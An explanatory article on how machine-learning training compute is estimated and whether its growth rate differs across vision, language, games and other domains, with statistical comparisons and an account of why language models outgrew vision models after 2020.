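# Whether training compute grows at the same rate in vision, language, games and other areas of machine learning

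## How training compute is measured and its growth rate estimated

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine learning model. It is one of the main inputs to progress in the field, along with data and algorithms, and the easiest to quantify. For machine learning as a whole, it has grown roughly four- to fivefold a year since 2010. That average combines models from different domains, such as image classification, language modelling, game playing and protein structure prediction. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) separated the domains and found similar growth in vision and language but no consistent trend in games. The reliability of such comparisons depends on how researchers estimate each model's training compute and how they calculate a growth rate from those estimates.

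### Units and conversions

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP per second is a different unit, which measures the speed of a chip. Some older work uses the petaflop/s-day, the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Prominent models since 2010 range from about 10¹⁴ FLOP to about 5 × 10²⁶, so researchers work with logarithms. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. If the base-10 logarithm of compute rises by *s* OOM a year, compute multiplies by 10ˢ every year. It doubles once the logarithm has risen by log₁₀ 2, or 0.301, so

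$$\text{doubling time in months} = \frac{12 \times 0.301}{s} = \frac{3.61}{s}$$

At a slope of 0.6 OOM a year, compute grows by a factor of 10^0.6 = 3.98, or about fourfold, each year and doubles every 3.61 / 0.6 = 6.0 months. Small differences in slope compound. Over ten years, compute grows by a factor of one million at 0.6 OOM a year and ten million at 0.7. Papers often round slopes to one decimal place, so a reported slope of 0.7 covers doubling times from 4.8 to 5.6 months. Where a paper gives both, the doubling time is the better number to compare.

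### Estimating the compute of a single model

Developers sometimes publish a model's training compute. More often outsiders have to estimate it, and they still use the two methods that Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez set out in 2018 in the appendix to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*.

One method is to count operations. A neural network handles each training example in a forward pass, which produces an output, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network's parameters. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a nonprofit institute that maintains a large public database of these figures, the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Hence

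$$\text{training compute} \approx 3 \times \text{FLOP per forward pass} \times \text{examples} \times \text{epochs}$$

where an epoch is one run through the training data. A forward pass needs about two FLOP per connection in the network, a multiplication and an addition. For language models in which every parameter is active, this gives the common shortcut of 6 × parameters × tokens × epochs, a token being a word or a piece of one.

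The original Transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design underlies most current language models, illustrates the calculation. Its encoder and decoder layers need about 2.5 × 10⁸ FLOP per token, and the final layer, which scores a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, adds 0.6 × 10⁸, for a total of 3.1 × 10⁸ per forward pass. Google trained the model for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 × 10⁹ tokens in all. Training compute is therefore 3 × (3.1 × 10⁸) × (7.5 × 10⁹), or about 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The shortcut, applied to all 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, which is nearly 40% too high. The excess comes from about 62 million parameters in embedding tables, which convert tokens into lists of numbers. The network looks these parameters up without doing arithmetic on them, so Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the current rulebook for the database, assigns them zero FLOP.

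The other method starts from the hardware:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{time} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak performance that a training run achieves. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, each with a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 33%, that comes to 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting the operations in AlexNet's training instead gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

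Such close agreement is partly luck, because utilisation is usually a guess. Epoch AI collected reported rates from 25% for GPT-3 to 62% for a Google system. But the researchers often assumed 10%, according to *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), Epoch AI's summary of the 2022 study. The number format matters even more. Among chips used in 2018 papers, average peak speed was about twelve times higher in 16-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit, and many papers do not state the format. For these reasons, counting operations is the database's preferred method wherever a paper gives enough detail.

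OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. When Epoch AI applied both methods to a few models, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. This test somewhat understates the error, since it is only possible for models whose developers disclosed a lot. Epoch AI now grades the estimates in its database, with 90% intervals of a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" and about 31 for "speculative". GPT-4's estimate is speculative because, as Epoch AI notes, it relies on second-hand reporting. When even second-hand reports are missing, Epoch AI can infer compute from a model's benchmark scores.

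Estimates for a single system can also differ by far more than any of these bands. OpenAI reported in 2018 that training compute had grown 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, which implies roughly 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. A later list of notable models by Epoch AI, with entries up to September 2025, gives 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about two hundred times less. Most of the system's compute went into simulated games that generated its training data, so the estimates may differ because they count those games differently.

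### Fitting a growth rate

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" systems published between 1952 and 2022. To qualify, a paper had to present a system that learns, report experiments and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one criterion of importance: more than 1,000 citations, historical significance, a major improvement on earlier results, or deployment in a notable setting. Recent papers have had little time to gather citations, so the researchers used their own judgement for papers from 2020 onward. For each system they recorded only the final training run, because papers seldom report the trial runs before it. They also excluded a few systems with unusually low compute, which particularly affects the data for games.

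They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against publication date:

$$\log_{10} C = a + s\,t$$

Here *C* is training compute, *t* is the date in years, *a* sets the level of the line and *s* is the slope in OOM per year. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on this scale.

Sevilla and colleagues used a bootstrap to test how much the slope depended on which models were in the sample. They had 98 models for the period from 2010 to 2022. In each of 1,000 rounds, they drew 98 times at random from that pool, so that some models appeared more than once and others not at all, and refitted the line. They also multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2, drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale, to mimic estimation errors. For all domains together, the estimated doubling time was 5.6 months, and the middle 95% of the results ranged from 5.0 to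 6.2 months.

The random factor widens the interval only a little. It adds a standard deviation of about 0.17 OOM, whereas models from a single year can differ by more than five OOM. Epoch AI's entries for 2017 range from 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for one image classifier, PyramidNet, to 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for another, JFT. The interval's width comes mostly from chance differences in which models are sampled, and these have a larger effect when the sample is small.

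Errors in compute estimates bias the growth rate only if they change over time, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. In 22 frontier training runs with known utilisation, Epoch AI found that utilisation had risen by about 1.1 times a year. Hardware-based estimates that assume constant utilisation would therefore miss about 0.04 OOM of growth a year, which is small next to a slope of 0.65. Uneven selection of papers can also change the slope. Sevilla and colleagues argue that adding little-cited papers evenly across the years should only lower the line, but such papers are easier to find when they are recent.

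### Which models the trend describes

A trend line fitted to all notable models, which include many small academic ones, describes the typical prominent system. Epoch AI's 2024 update of the trend also estimated growth for frontier models, defined as those in the top ten by training compute when released. From 2010 to May 2024, compute grew 4.1 times a year for notable models (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6) and 5.3 times a year for frontier models (4.9 to 5.7). Much of this difference comes from the years before 2018, after which frontier growth slowed to about 4.2 times a year.

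Record-setters, meaning models that used more compute than every model before them, are a much smaller group, with only 26 in the 2022 data going back to the 1950s. Sevilla and colleagues caution against fitting trends to them. Records can only rise, and one unusually large project can prevent new ones for years. From 2016 to 2022, the doubling time for record-setters was 7.5 months with AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master left out. It was longer with both included, but the paper gives two figures, a year in the text and 8.5 months in the table. Under the later, lower estimates of their compute, neither system would have set a record.

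### Growth rates for the field as a whole

The newest estimate comes from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026. It covers only frontier language models, so it does not directly continue the earlier series. The table converts each result into both units.

| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | About 15 well-known, compute-heavy results | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
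| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 98 milestone models | 2010–2022 | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | All notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top 10 at release | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Top 5 language models | Since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

Amodei and Hernandez's doubling time of 3.4 months is an outlier among the estimates. Their small sample was not the main reason, because Sevilla and colleagues found a similar doubling time of 3.7 months when they restricted their own data to the 31 models from the years between AlexNet and AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor. Either growth slowed after 2017, or a separate class of very expensive corporate projects appeared around 2015 and steepened any single trend line fitted to the period. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the second explanation but said they were not confident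 in the distinction between the two classes. The revised figure for AlphaGo Zero also reduces the increase since AlexNet from 300,000-fold to about 1,400-fold, which lengthens the doubling time between those two models to nearly six months. This calculation uses only two points and cannot replace refitting the whole sample, but it suggests that the 3.4-month figure depended considerably on one uncertain estimate.

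The results from 2022 onward agree fairly well. From its 2024 fits, Epoch AI concluded that training compute grows four to five times a year. It tested this range by extrapolating from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. At four times a year, the largest model in March 2023 would have used 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at five times a year it would have used 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released that month, used 2 × 10²⁵. Its later regression on 428 notable models gives growth of 4.7 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2.

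Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, with an interval of four to six. That interval overlaps with the earlier all-domain estimates, so the 2026 figure is not evidence of acceleration. The same summary lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. Developers have released many stronger models since then, so compute figures for the newest systems are probably missing, which makes the recent end of the trend less certain.

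### What the final run leaves out

All of these rates describe final training runs, but companies spend most of their research compute on other work, including small-scale experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The shares were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public.

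Epoch AI based its OpenAI figure on press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". It assumed two years, which doubles the research cost and brings the total to $5 billion. It then calculated the cost of the final runs from estimates of chip numbers and running time, such as 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5. The resulting shares measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher.

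A constant share would not change the growth rate. But Denain and Wu have data for only one period at each of three companies, which is too little to tell whether the share is stable over time, let alone whether it is the same for laboratories that train language models and those that train systems to play games.

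## The 2022 comparison of vision, language and other domains

Sevilla and colleagues compared domains in an appendix to their 2022 paper. They had reason to expect differences because vision and language models have different architectures and so might follow different scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its compute, size or data. If doubling compute improves a language model more than an image classifier, developers have more reason to pay for large language models, and training compute should grow faster in language.

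All domains use much the same chips, so better hardware should raise compute similarly in each. But Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending and a smaller part to hardware, and spending can easily differ between domains.

### Results by domain

The researchers sorted their models into vision, language, games and "other", and fitted a separate trend line to each group for 2009 to 2022. The table below gives their doubling times, with slopes and standard errors calculated from them. It leaves out the 13 game-playing systems, which were too scattered to give a usable growth rate.

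| Domain | Models | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Slope in OOM a year (standard error) | Growth per year | Trend line in FLOP, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 6.0 (5.1–7.4) | 0.60 (0.06) | 4.0× | 6 × 10¹⁴ to 6 × 10²¹ |
| Language | 36 | 4.8 (4.1–6.2) | 0.75 (0.08) | 5.7× | 1 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10²³ |
| Other | 19 | 6.8 (5.8–8.2) | 0.53 (0.05) | 3.4× | 1 × 10¹⁶ to 7 × 10²¹ |

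Sevilla and colleagues concluded that vision and language follow the same doubling pattern as the whole dataset, and that the other domains seem to do so too when pooled. Comparing domains with the whole dataset is a weak test, because vision and language models make up more than 60% of it, so the overall trend is largely an average of those two and will usually resemble them. Even so, the overall doubling time of 5.6 months falls just outside the interval for the pooled other domains. Comparing the domains with each other is more informative.

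### What the "other" group contains

The "Other" category combines every domain with fewer than ten systems in the dataset, including drawing, speech, driving, robotics, recommender systems and multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data such as text and images. Its 19 models cover at least six domains, so each domain has about three on average, too few to fit a separate line to each.

A pooled trend can differ from the trend in every domain it contains. Suppose speech models used 10¹⁷ FLOP each from 2012 to 2016, and an equal number of image generators used 10²² FLOP each from 2019 to 2021. Compute did not grow within either domain, but a line fitted to both groups would rise by about 0.8 OOM a year because the dataset shifted from speech models to image generators.

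A pooled growth rate may describe a single domain poorly. The doubling time of 6.8 months does not fit speech models, whose training compute stayed roughly flat for years and then jumped. In Epoch AI's later and larger list, the four speech models from 2012 to 2018 all used between 1.3 × 10¹⁷ and 4.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The next one, from January 2020, used 8.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly 20,000 times as much as the model from 18 months earlier.

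The "other" group has the smallest standard error in the table, although it has the fewest models. The bootstrap draws repeatedly from the same 19 models, so the standard error measures how stable the average trend of that mixture is, not how similarly its members grew. It could still be small if robotics had followed a quite different trend from recommender systems.

### Whether vision and language grew at the same rate

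The doubling times for vision and language differ by 1.2 months. Converting them to slopes makes it easier to judge whether this difference could be chance, because the uncertainty in a doubling time is lopsided. The vision interval extends 0.9 months below the estimate and 1.4 months above it, but as a slope it runs from 0.49 to 0.71 OOM a year, which is almost symmetric around the estimate of 0.60.

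Fitzmaurice, Lipsitz and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Methods of Determining Confidence Intervals for Functions of Estimates*, explain how to compare two published estimates when a paper does not report the comparison itself. If the errors are roughly normal, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so dividing its full width by 3.92 recovers the standard error. This works for bootstrap intervals too. For vision and language,

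$$\mathrm{SE}_V = \frac{0.71 - 0.49}{3.92} = 0.056 \qquad \mathrm{SE}_L = \frac{0.88 - 0.58}{3.92} = 0.076$$

The standard error of the difference also depends on the correlation ρ between the two errors:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{L-V} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_L^2 + \mathrm{SE}_V^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_L\,\mathrm{SE}_V}$$

The two groups consist of different models, so ρ should be close to zero, which gives a standard error of 0.094. The difference in slope is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15 OOM a year, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.34. If the true growth rates were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 11% of the time.

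The language estimate may be less precise than this calculation assumes. Sevilla and colleagues also report intervals for the slopes, and the upper end for language is 1.0 OOM a year. A doubling time of 4.1 months corresponds to only 0.88 OOM a year, and rounding cannot explain the difference. Using 1.0 as the upper end would raise the standard error for language to about 0.1 and make the gap even less certain.

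So the data do not clearly establish a difference. That is not the same as establishing equality, and Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe confusing the two as one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature. A small or noisy sample can easily fail to detect a difference that is real. To support a claim of equality, researchers have to decide how large a difference they would still regard as negligible, then test whether they can rule out anything larger. In practice they check that the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the chosen bounds. (It is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each.)

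The estimated gap, if real, is hardly negligible. Over ten years, language compute would double 25 times (every 4.8 months) and vision compute 20 times (every 6.0 months), so language compute would grow 2⁵ = 32 times more. Even a gap of 0.1 OOM a year produces a tenfold difference in that time, so 0.1 seems a generous upper bound for a negligible gap.

The 90% interval for the gap between the vision and language growth rates runs from −0.01 to 0.31 OOM a year, far outside a bound of 0.1. The two domains would count as equivalent only with a bound of about 0.31, which would allow a more than thousandfold difference after ten years. The sample was too small to show equivalence to within 0.1 OOM a year. Even if the true growth rates were identical, a study with the same scatter and range of dates would need nearly eight times as many models, or about 190 in vision and 275 in language, to have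 an 80% chance of showing it.

If anything, the evidence leans towards faster growth in language. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends likelihood ratios as one way to weigh "no difference" against a specific alternative. With the estimate and standard error above, the observed gap is about three times as likely if the true gap is 0.1 OOM a year as if it is zero. By a convention Halsey cites, evidence is moderately strong once the ratio reaches eight.

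Language and "other" differ more clearly, by 0.22 OOM a year, with a standard error of 0.09 and a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.40. Over ten years, that gap would multiply to a factor of about 160. The two intervals for doubling time overlap between 5.8 and 6.2 months, but overlapping intervals do not imply that two estimates are compatible. Fitzmaurice and colleagues point out that judging by overlap amounts to assuming that ρ is −1, meaning that the errors always push the two estimates in opposite directions.

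This result warrants caution. With three pairs of domains to compare, the usual 5% threshold is too lenient, and dividing it by three gives 1.7%. The gap between language and "other" has a p-value of about 1.3%, but using the wider interval for language raises it to about 4.5%, above the stricter threshold. "Other" is also a mixture of domains, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of them language outgrew.

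None of these calculations account for how the researchers selected models for the dataset. They picked recent papers by judgement, and if they were more likely to notice very large language models than equally important small ones, this would have made the language trend steeper.

### Growth rates and levels of compute

Training compute can grow at the same rate in two domains even when one uses much more of it than the other. Their trend lines are then parallel on a logarithmic scale, a constant factor apart.

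By the end of the period, the language line had reached 2 × 10²³ FLOP and the vision line 6 × 10²¹, about a thirtieth as much. The two lines may not end in the same month, but at vision's growth rate a six-month mismatch would account for only a factor of two. If both domains then grew at 0.6 OOM a year, vision would stay about two and a half years behind language, a gap that comparing growth rates alone would not reveal.

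The starting levels are harder to compare, because the lines seem to cover different periods. Language compute rose by 6.3 OOM along its line, which takes a little over eight years at 0.75 OOM a year. Vision compute rose by 7 OOM, which takes nearly twelve years at 0.60 OOM a year. The language line therefore probably begins around 2013 or 2014, several years after the vision line. About eight years before its end, the vision line is at roughly 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about half the starting level for language. On these fits, most of the thirtyfold gap opened up during those eight years. This widening follows from the difference in slopes, so it is as uncertain as that difference.

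These levels describe the typical milestone model in each domain. The pattern was different for the largest models. According to Epoch AI, the largest vision and language models used similar amounts of compute until 2020, when the language models began to use more.

### The earlier study of parameter counts

A year before the compute study, some of the same researchers had compared domains by model size. For Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* (2021), Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón collected the trainable parameter counts of 139 systems. Parameter counts are easier to obtain than training compute because papers usually report them or describe the architecture in enough detail to calculate them.

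From 2000 until some point between 2016 and 2018, parameter counts doubled every 18 to 24 months in all the domains the researchers studied, with no jump around 2012, when deep learning took off. Parameter counts in language then began to grow faster, doubling every four to eight months according to two passages in the study and every three to five according to another. The researchers estimated all of these figures by eye, without a fitted line or an interval. They also warned that they had tended to include large models built to test the limits of size, which could exaggerate the change in language.

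They offered several possible explanations for the difference between language and vision. Language architectures might benefit more from greater size, a shortage of training data might hold vision back, or vision models might need more compute per parameter. Language researchers might also have been ahead in experimenting with large models, perhaps because they had more resources.

*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with 238 models, replaced the earlier estimates by eye with regressions. It found that before 2018, model size grew by 0.1 OOM a year in every domain. The doubling time for all domains together was 39 months, much longer than the earlier estimate, possibly because the regression line starts in 1952 instead of 2000. From 2018 to 2022, a single line through all the models rises by 0.9 OOM a year. Part of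 this increase came from a new cluster of models with more than 70 billion parameters, all of them in language or "other". Among models below 20 billion parameters, size grew by 0.5 OOM a year, fastest in language and "other", followed by vision and then games.

A jump in the size of language models does not necessarily imply a jump in their training compute, because compute depends on the amount of training data as well as on parameters. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rates of the two add up. After the break, parameter counts doubled every four to eight months, which is growth of 0.45 to 0.90 OOM a year. Total compute in language grew by 0.75 OOM a year, so larger models could account for most or all of that growth. Before the break, parameters grew by only 0.15 to 0.20 OOM a year, but compute could still have grown quickly if developers were training on much more data. Villalobos and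 colleagues noticed that model size accelerated around 2018, whereas earlier work had placed a similar acceleration in compute in 2015. To explain the gap, they suggest that researchers were shifting their attention to language, where models have many parameters relative to the compute they use.

The "other" group was among the fastest-growing by parameters after 2018, but it has the slowest growth in the compute table, which covers a longer period. Recommender systems may be part of the reason, because they can take little compute to train for their size. The largest model in the 2021 study was a Facebook recommender with 12 trillion parameters. Epoch AI lists one of Facebook's earlier recommenders at 4.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than the original Transformer.

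However, the parameter counts raise the question of whether language compute also accelerated when models began to grow faster. If it did, a single line fitted from about 2013 to 2022 would average a slower period with a faster one, and could make growth in language look closer to growth in vision than it was by the end. A later fit is consistent with this. Epoch AI estimates that compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from June 2017 to May 2024, compared with 5.7 in the 2022 table.

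## How language models outgrew vision models after 2020

At the end of 2019, the largest vision and language models had used similar amounts of training compute. Noisy Student, an image classifier from Google and Carnegie Mellon University, took 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, and T5-11B, a Google text model, took 3.3 × 10²². By February 2023, the largest model built for vision alone was Google's image classifier ViT-22B, at 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest language model was Minerva, which Google had trained to solve mathematical and scientific problems. It took 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, fourteen times as much as ViT-22B. By these estimates, all from Epoch AI, the training compute of the largest vision model grew by a factor of 1.8 a year over this period, and that of the largest language model by a factor of 3.9.

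### How the gap opened

Growth rates between two records are noisy because they depend on only two models and their dates. The table shows the training compute, in FLOP, of the largest models at several points in time. It leaves out models that Epoch AI counts under both vision and language.

| Date | Largest language model | Largest vision model | Language ÷ vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | SNM-skip, 3.0 × 10²⁰ | VGG16, 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 25 |
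| May 2018 | GNMT, 6.6 × 10²¹ | ResNeXt-101, 8.7 × 10²¹ | 0.8 |
| November 2019 | T5-11B, 3.3 × 10²² | Noisy Student, 2.6 × 10²² | 1.3 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, 3.1 × 10²³ | Noisy Student, 2.6 × 10²² | 12 |
| June 2022 | Minerva, 2.7 × 10²⁴ | CoCa, 7.3 × 10²² | 37 |
| February 2023 | Minerva, 2.7 × 10²⁴ | ViT-22B, 1.9 × 10²³ | 14 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ | ViT-22B, 1.9 × 10²³ | 200 |

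Nearly all of the February 2023 gap between the language and vision records opened within seven months of Noisy Student, when GPT-3 raised the language record to more than nine times its 2019 level. From then until ViT-22B, the records grew at almost the same rate, 2.2 times a year in language and 2.1 in vision. The figures of 3.9 and 1.8 therefore average GPT-3's large jump with a period of roughly parallel growth.

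These growth rates depend heavily on the end date. If the comparison stops in June 2022, when Minerva came out, training compute grew just over 5 times a year for language and 1.5 times for vision. If it runs to March 2023 and includes GPT-4, which also accepts images, the language rate is 6.9 times a year. Language had led by more than fourteenfold before, with a 25-fold lead in 2014, but vision had caught up by 2018, whereas the gap did not close again after 2020.

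The estimate for ViT-22B may also be too low by half. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, report that they trained the model for 177,000 steps on batches of about 65,000 images, each cut into 256 patches that the model treats as tokens. That makes 2.9 × 10¹² tokens, and the usual shortcut gives

$$6 \times (2.17 \times 10^{10}) \times (2.9 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

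The reported training speed supports the higher estimate. A speed of 1,150 tokens per second per core at 54.9% utilisation implies hardware with a peak of 2.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about the peak of a whole TPU v4 chip. Each chip has two cores, so reading "per core" as half a chip would halve the training time and produce Epoch AI's figure. With the higher estimate, the vision record grew by a factor of 2.3 a year and still fell behind language, but the gap in February 2023 was sevenfold, smaller than with the lower estimate.

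### Catching up with the frontier

Epoch AI found that training compute for notable language models grew 9.5 times a year, about twice the rate for frontier models over a similar period. But when it fitted a trend to the ten largest language models at each date, growth slowed to 5.0 times a year after about mid-2020, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.3.

Epoch AI's explanation is that language was catching up. A domain that has attracted little investment starts well below the frontier, so developers can scale its models quickly by using chips and budgets that other domains already use. Once its largest models reach the frontier, further growth requires larger clusters and budgets than anyone has used before, and the domain can grow only as fast as the frontier does. If a domain starts *D* orders of magnitude behind, and its compute grows at *s* while the frontier grows at *f*, it catches up after

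$$t = \frac{D}{s - f}$$

years. At 9.5 times a year (0.98 OOM) against 4.2 for the frontier (0.62 OOM), a domain that starts a hundredfold behind needs between five and six years.

OpenAI's GPT series is an extreme example of this pattern. GPT-1, from June 2018, used 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, and GPT-3 used 17,000 times as much two years later. GPT-4 came nearly three years after GPT-3 and used 68 times as much as GPT-3, a growth factor of 4.5 per year.

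Growth in the training compute of the largest language models seems to have slowed around 2020, rather than continuing at a constant rate higher than in other domains. Epoch AI compared a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which represents constant growth, with a line that bends once, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The bent line scored better in 98% of bootstrap resamples. The most likely date for the bend is June 2020, within a month of GPT-3, although the interval runs from April 2019 to December 2021. A third model, in which compute also jumps at that point, fitted about equally well and gave growth of 6.7 times a year afterwards. Epoch AI therefore does not rule out growth of up to 7 times a year, which would mean the slowdown was small.

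For all notable language models, not just the top ten, the straight line fit better overall, and the bent line fit better in only 23% of resamples. This is compatible with catching up if smaller language models were still closing in on the largest ones. Top language models grew at close to the same rate as the frontier after 2020, but this adds little support for catching up, because most frontier models were by then language models and the two rates would match almost automatically.

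The larger difficulty is that catching up explains why language grew quickly and then slowed down, but not why vision fell behind. In 2019, the largest vision model was about as close to the frontier as T5-11B. If reaching the frontier were enough to keep a domain there, vision would have stayed level. The two domains diverged because vision stopped keeping pace, so their largest models did grow at different rates.

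Training compute grew faster for typical vision models than for the record, the most compute used to train any vision model. According to a footnote in Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, compute grew by a factor of about 4 a year for vision, 10 for language and 5 for frontier models over roughly the six years to early 2024. The footnote gives no uncertainty interval, but its vision figure equals the rate in the 2022 study. A trend through all vision models can rise faster than the record if the small models disappear. The smallest vision model in Epoch AI's list used 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for 2017 and 4.9 × 10²¹ for 2023, an increase of about two million times. The record rose less than a hundredfold in the same period.

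### Why standalone vision models fell behind

Epoch AI attributes the rapid scaling of language models to the success of the Transformer architecture. This helps explain why language models grew so quickly, but vision researchers soon had the same architecture. Google applied it to images in October 2020, five months after GPT-3. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) studied how error falls with model size, data and compute, and trained a vision model with two billion parameters.

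Djolonga and colleagues ran into a technical problem when scaling further. At around eight billion parameters, training began normally and then diverged within a few thousand steps. A Transformer assigns scores that determine how much each part of an image draws on every other part. These scores grew beyond 50,000, so each part drew almost entirely on a single other part. The researchers solved this by normalising the quantities from which the model calculates the scores. The instability may have delayed larger vision models, which in early 2023 had "trailed far behind language models". The largest conventional vision Transformer then had 4 billion parameters, compared with 540 billion in language. But the solution has been public since February 2023, and Epoch AI's list, which runs to September 2025, contains no larger image classifier.

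There is better evidence that larger models brought little improvement on ImageNet, the standard benchmark, which tests whether a model can assign photographs to 1,000 categories. Zhai and colleagues' model classified 90.45% correctly in 2021. After fine-tuning, ViT-22B scored 90.62%, slightly below the 90.70% of ViT-e, which has less than a fifth as many parameters. A developer who judged progress by ImageNet would therefore have had no reason to pay for the larger model.

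Scale still helped on other tests. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, accuracy rose from 72.5% for ViT-e to 76.7% for ViT-22B. When Djolonga and colleagues trained models to outline objects in images using only 1,200 examples, ViT-22B scored 44.7 and an earlier two-billion-parameter model scored 42.4, but the difference disappeared when they used the full training set. So visual ability could still improve with scale after ImageNet accuracy had saturated. That saturation may explain why developers stopped scaling, but this is an inference from the results, since nobody has documented their decisions.

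A shortage of labelled images is a weaker explanation. Google trained ViT-22B on about four billion images, which it had labelled semi-automatically from a set of 30,000 labels, and made about three passes through them. At 256 tokens per image, the dataset contained around one trillion distinct tokens. PaLM, the 540-billion-parameter language model from which Google built Minerva, was trained on about 0.8 trillion, judging by its training compute. An image patch and a piece of a word carry different amounts of information, but the image dataset was not small. Vision models can also learn without labels. Meta trained DINOv2 on unlabelled images in 2023, but used only 7.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

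Data could still become a constraint for larger vision models. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on text and images together and measured how best to divide a compute budget *C* between model size and data. The best amount of data grew as *C*^0.53 for text and *C*^0.63 for images. With ten times as much compute, a developer should use 3.4 times as much text but 4.3 times as much image data. As a model grows from one billion to 100 billion parameters, the best ratio of image data to text data rises fourteenfold. But these experiments reached only 10²¹ FLOP and measured how well models generate images, so they are weak evidence about why classifiers stalled at 10²³ FLOP. Tong, Fan and colleagues also point out that vast amounts of unlabelled video remain largely unused.

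Commercial demand could explain why the gap between language and vision models later widened from 14-fold to 200-fold, but revenue from ChatGPT cannot have opened it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which Epoch AI mentions as one of the most successful applications of language models, in November 2022, two and a half years after the gap appeared. Testing whether demand widened the gap would require figures for spending by domain, which developers rarely publish.

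The clearest change after 2022 is that vision became part of multimodal models. Epoch AI's list has 13 vision models from 2021, five from 2022, four from 2023, two from 2024 and none from the first nine months of 2025. The number of models that combine language and vision rose from five in 2021 to 15 in 2023 and was 14 in 2024. The criteria for inclusion somewhat exaggerate the decline in vision models. To qualify as highly cited, a model now needs more than 5,000 citations, which disadvantages recent papers even more than the earlier threshold of 1,000 did. A model can also qualify by costing more than a million dollars to train, which favours large multimodal systems.

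Multimodal models need only a small vision component. According to *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), most vision-language models connect an already trained language model to a separately trained vision encoder, a network that converts images into a form the language model can process. One common encoder is SigLIP, and *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) uses a version with about 400 million parameters. Google trained SigLIP with 4.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than Noisy Student required. Developers who can get useful visual abilities this way have little reason to build a vision model larger than ViT-22B.

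The move to multimodal models fits the slow growth in training compute for vision models since 2022, but growth was also slow between 2019 and 2022, when few large multimodal models existed. The first multimodal model in Epoch AI's list to exceed 10²³ FLOP was DeepMind's Flamingo, in April 2022. Saturation on ImageNet fits these earlier years better, at least from 2021.

### Domain labels and inherited compute

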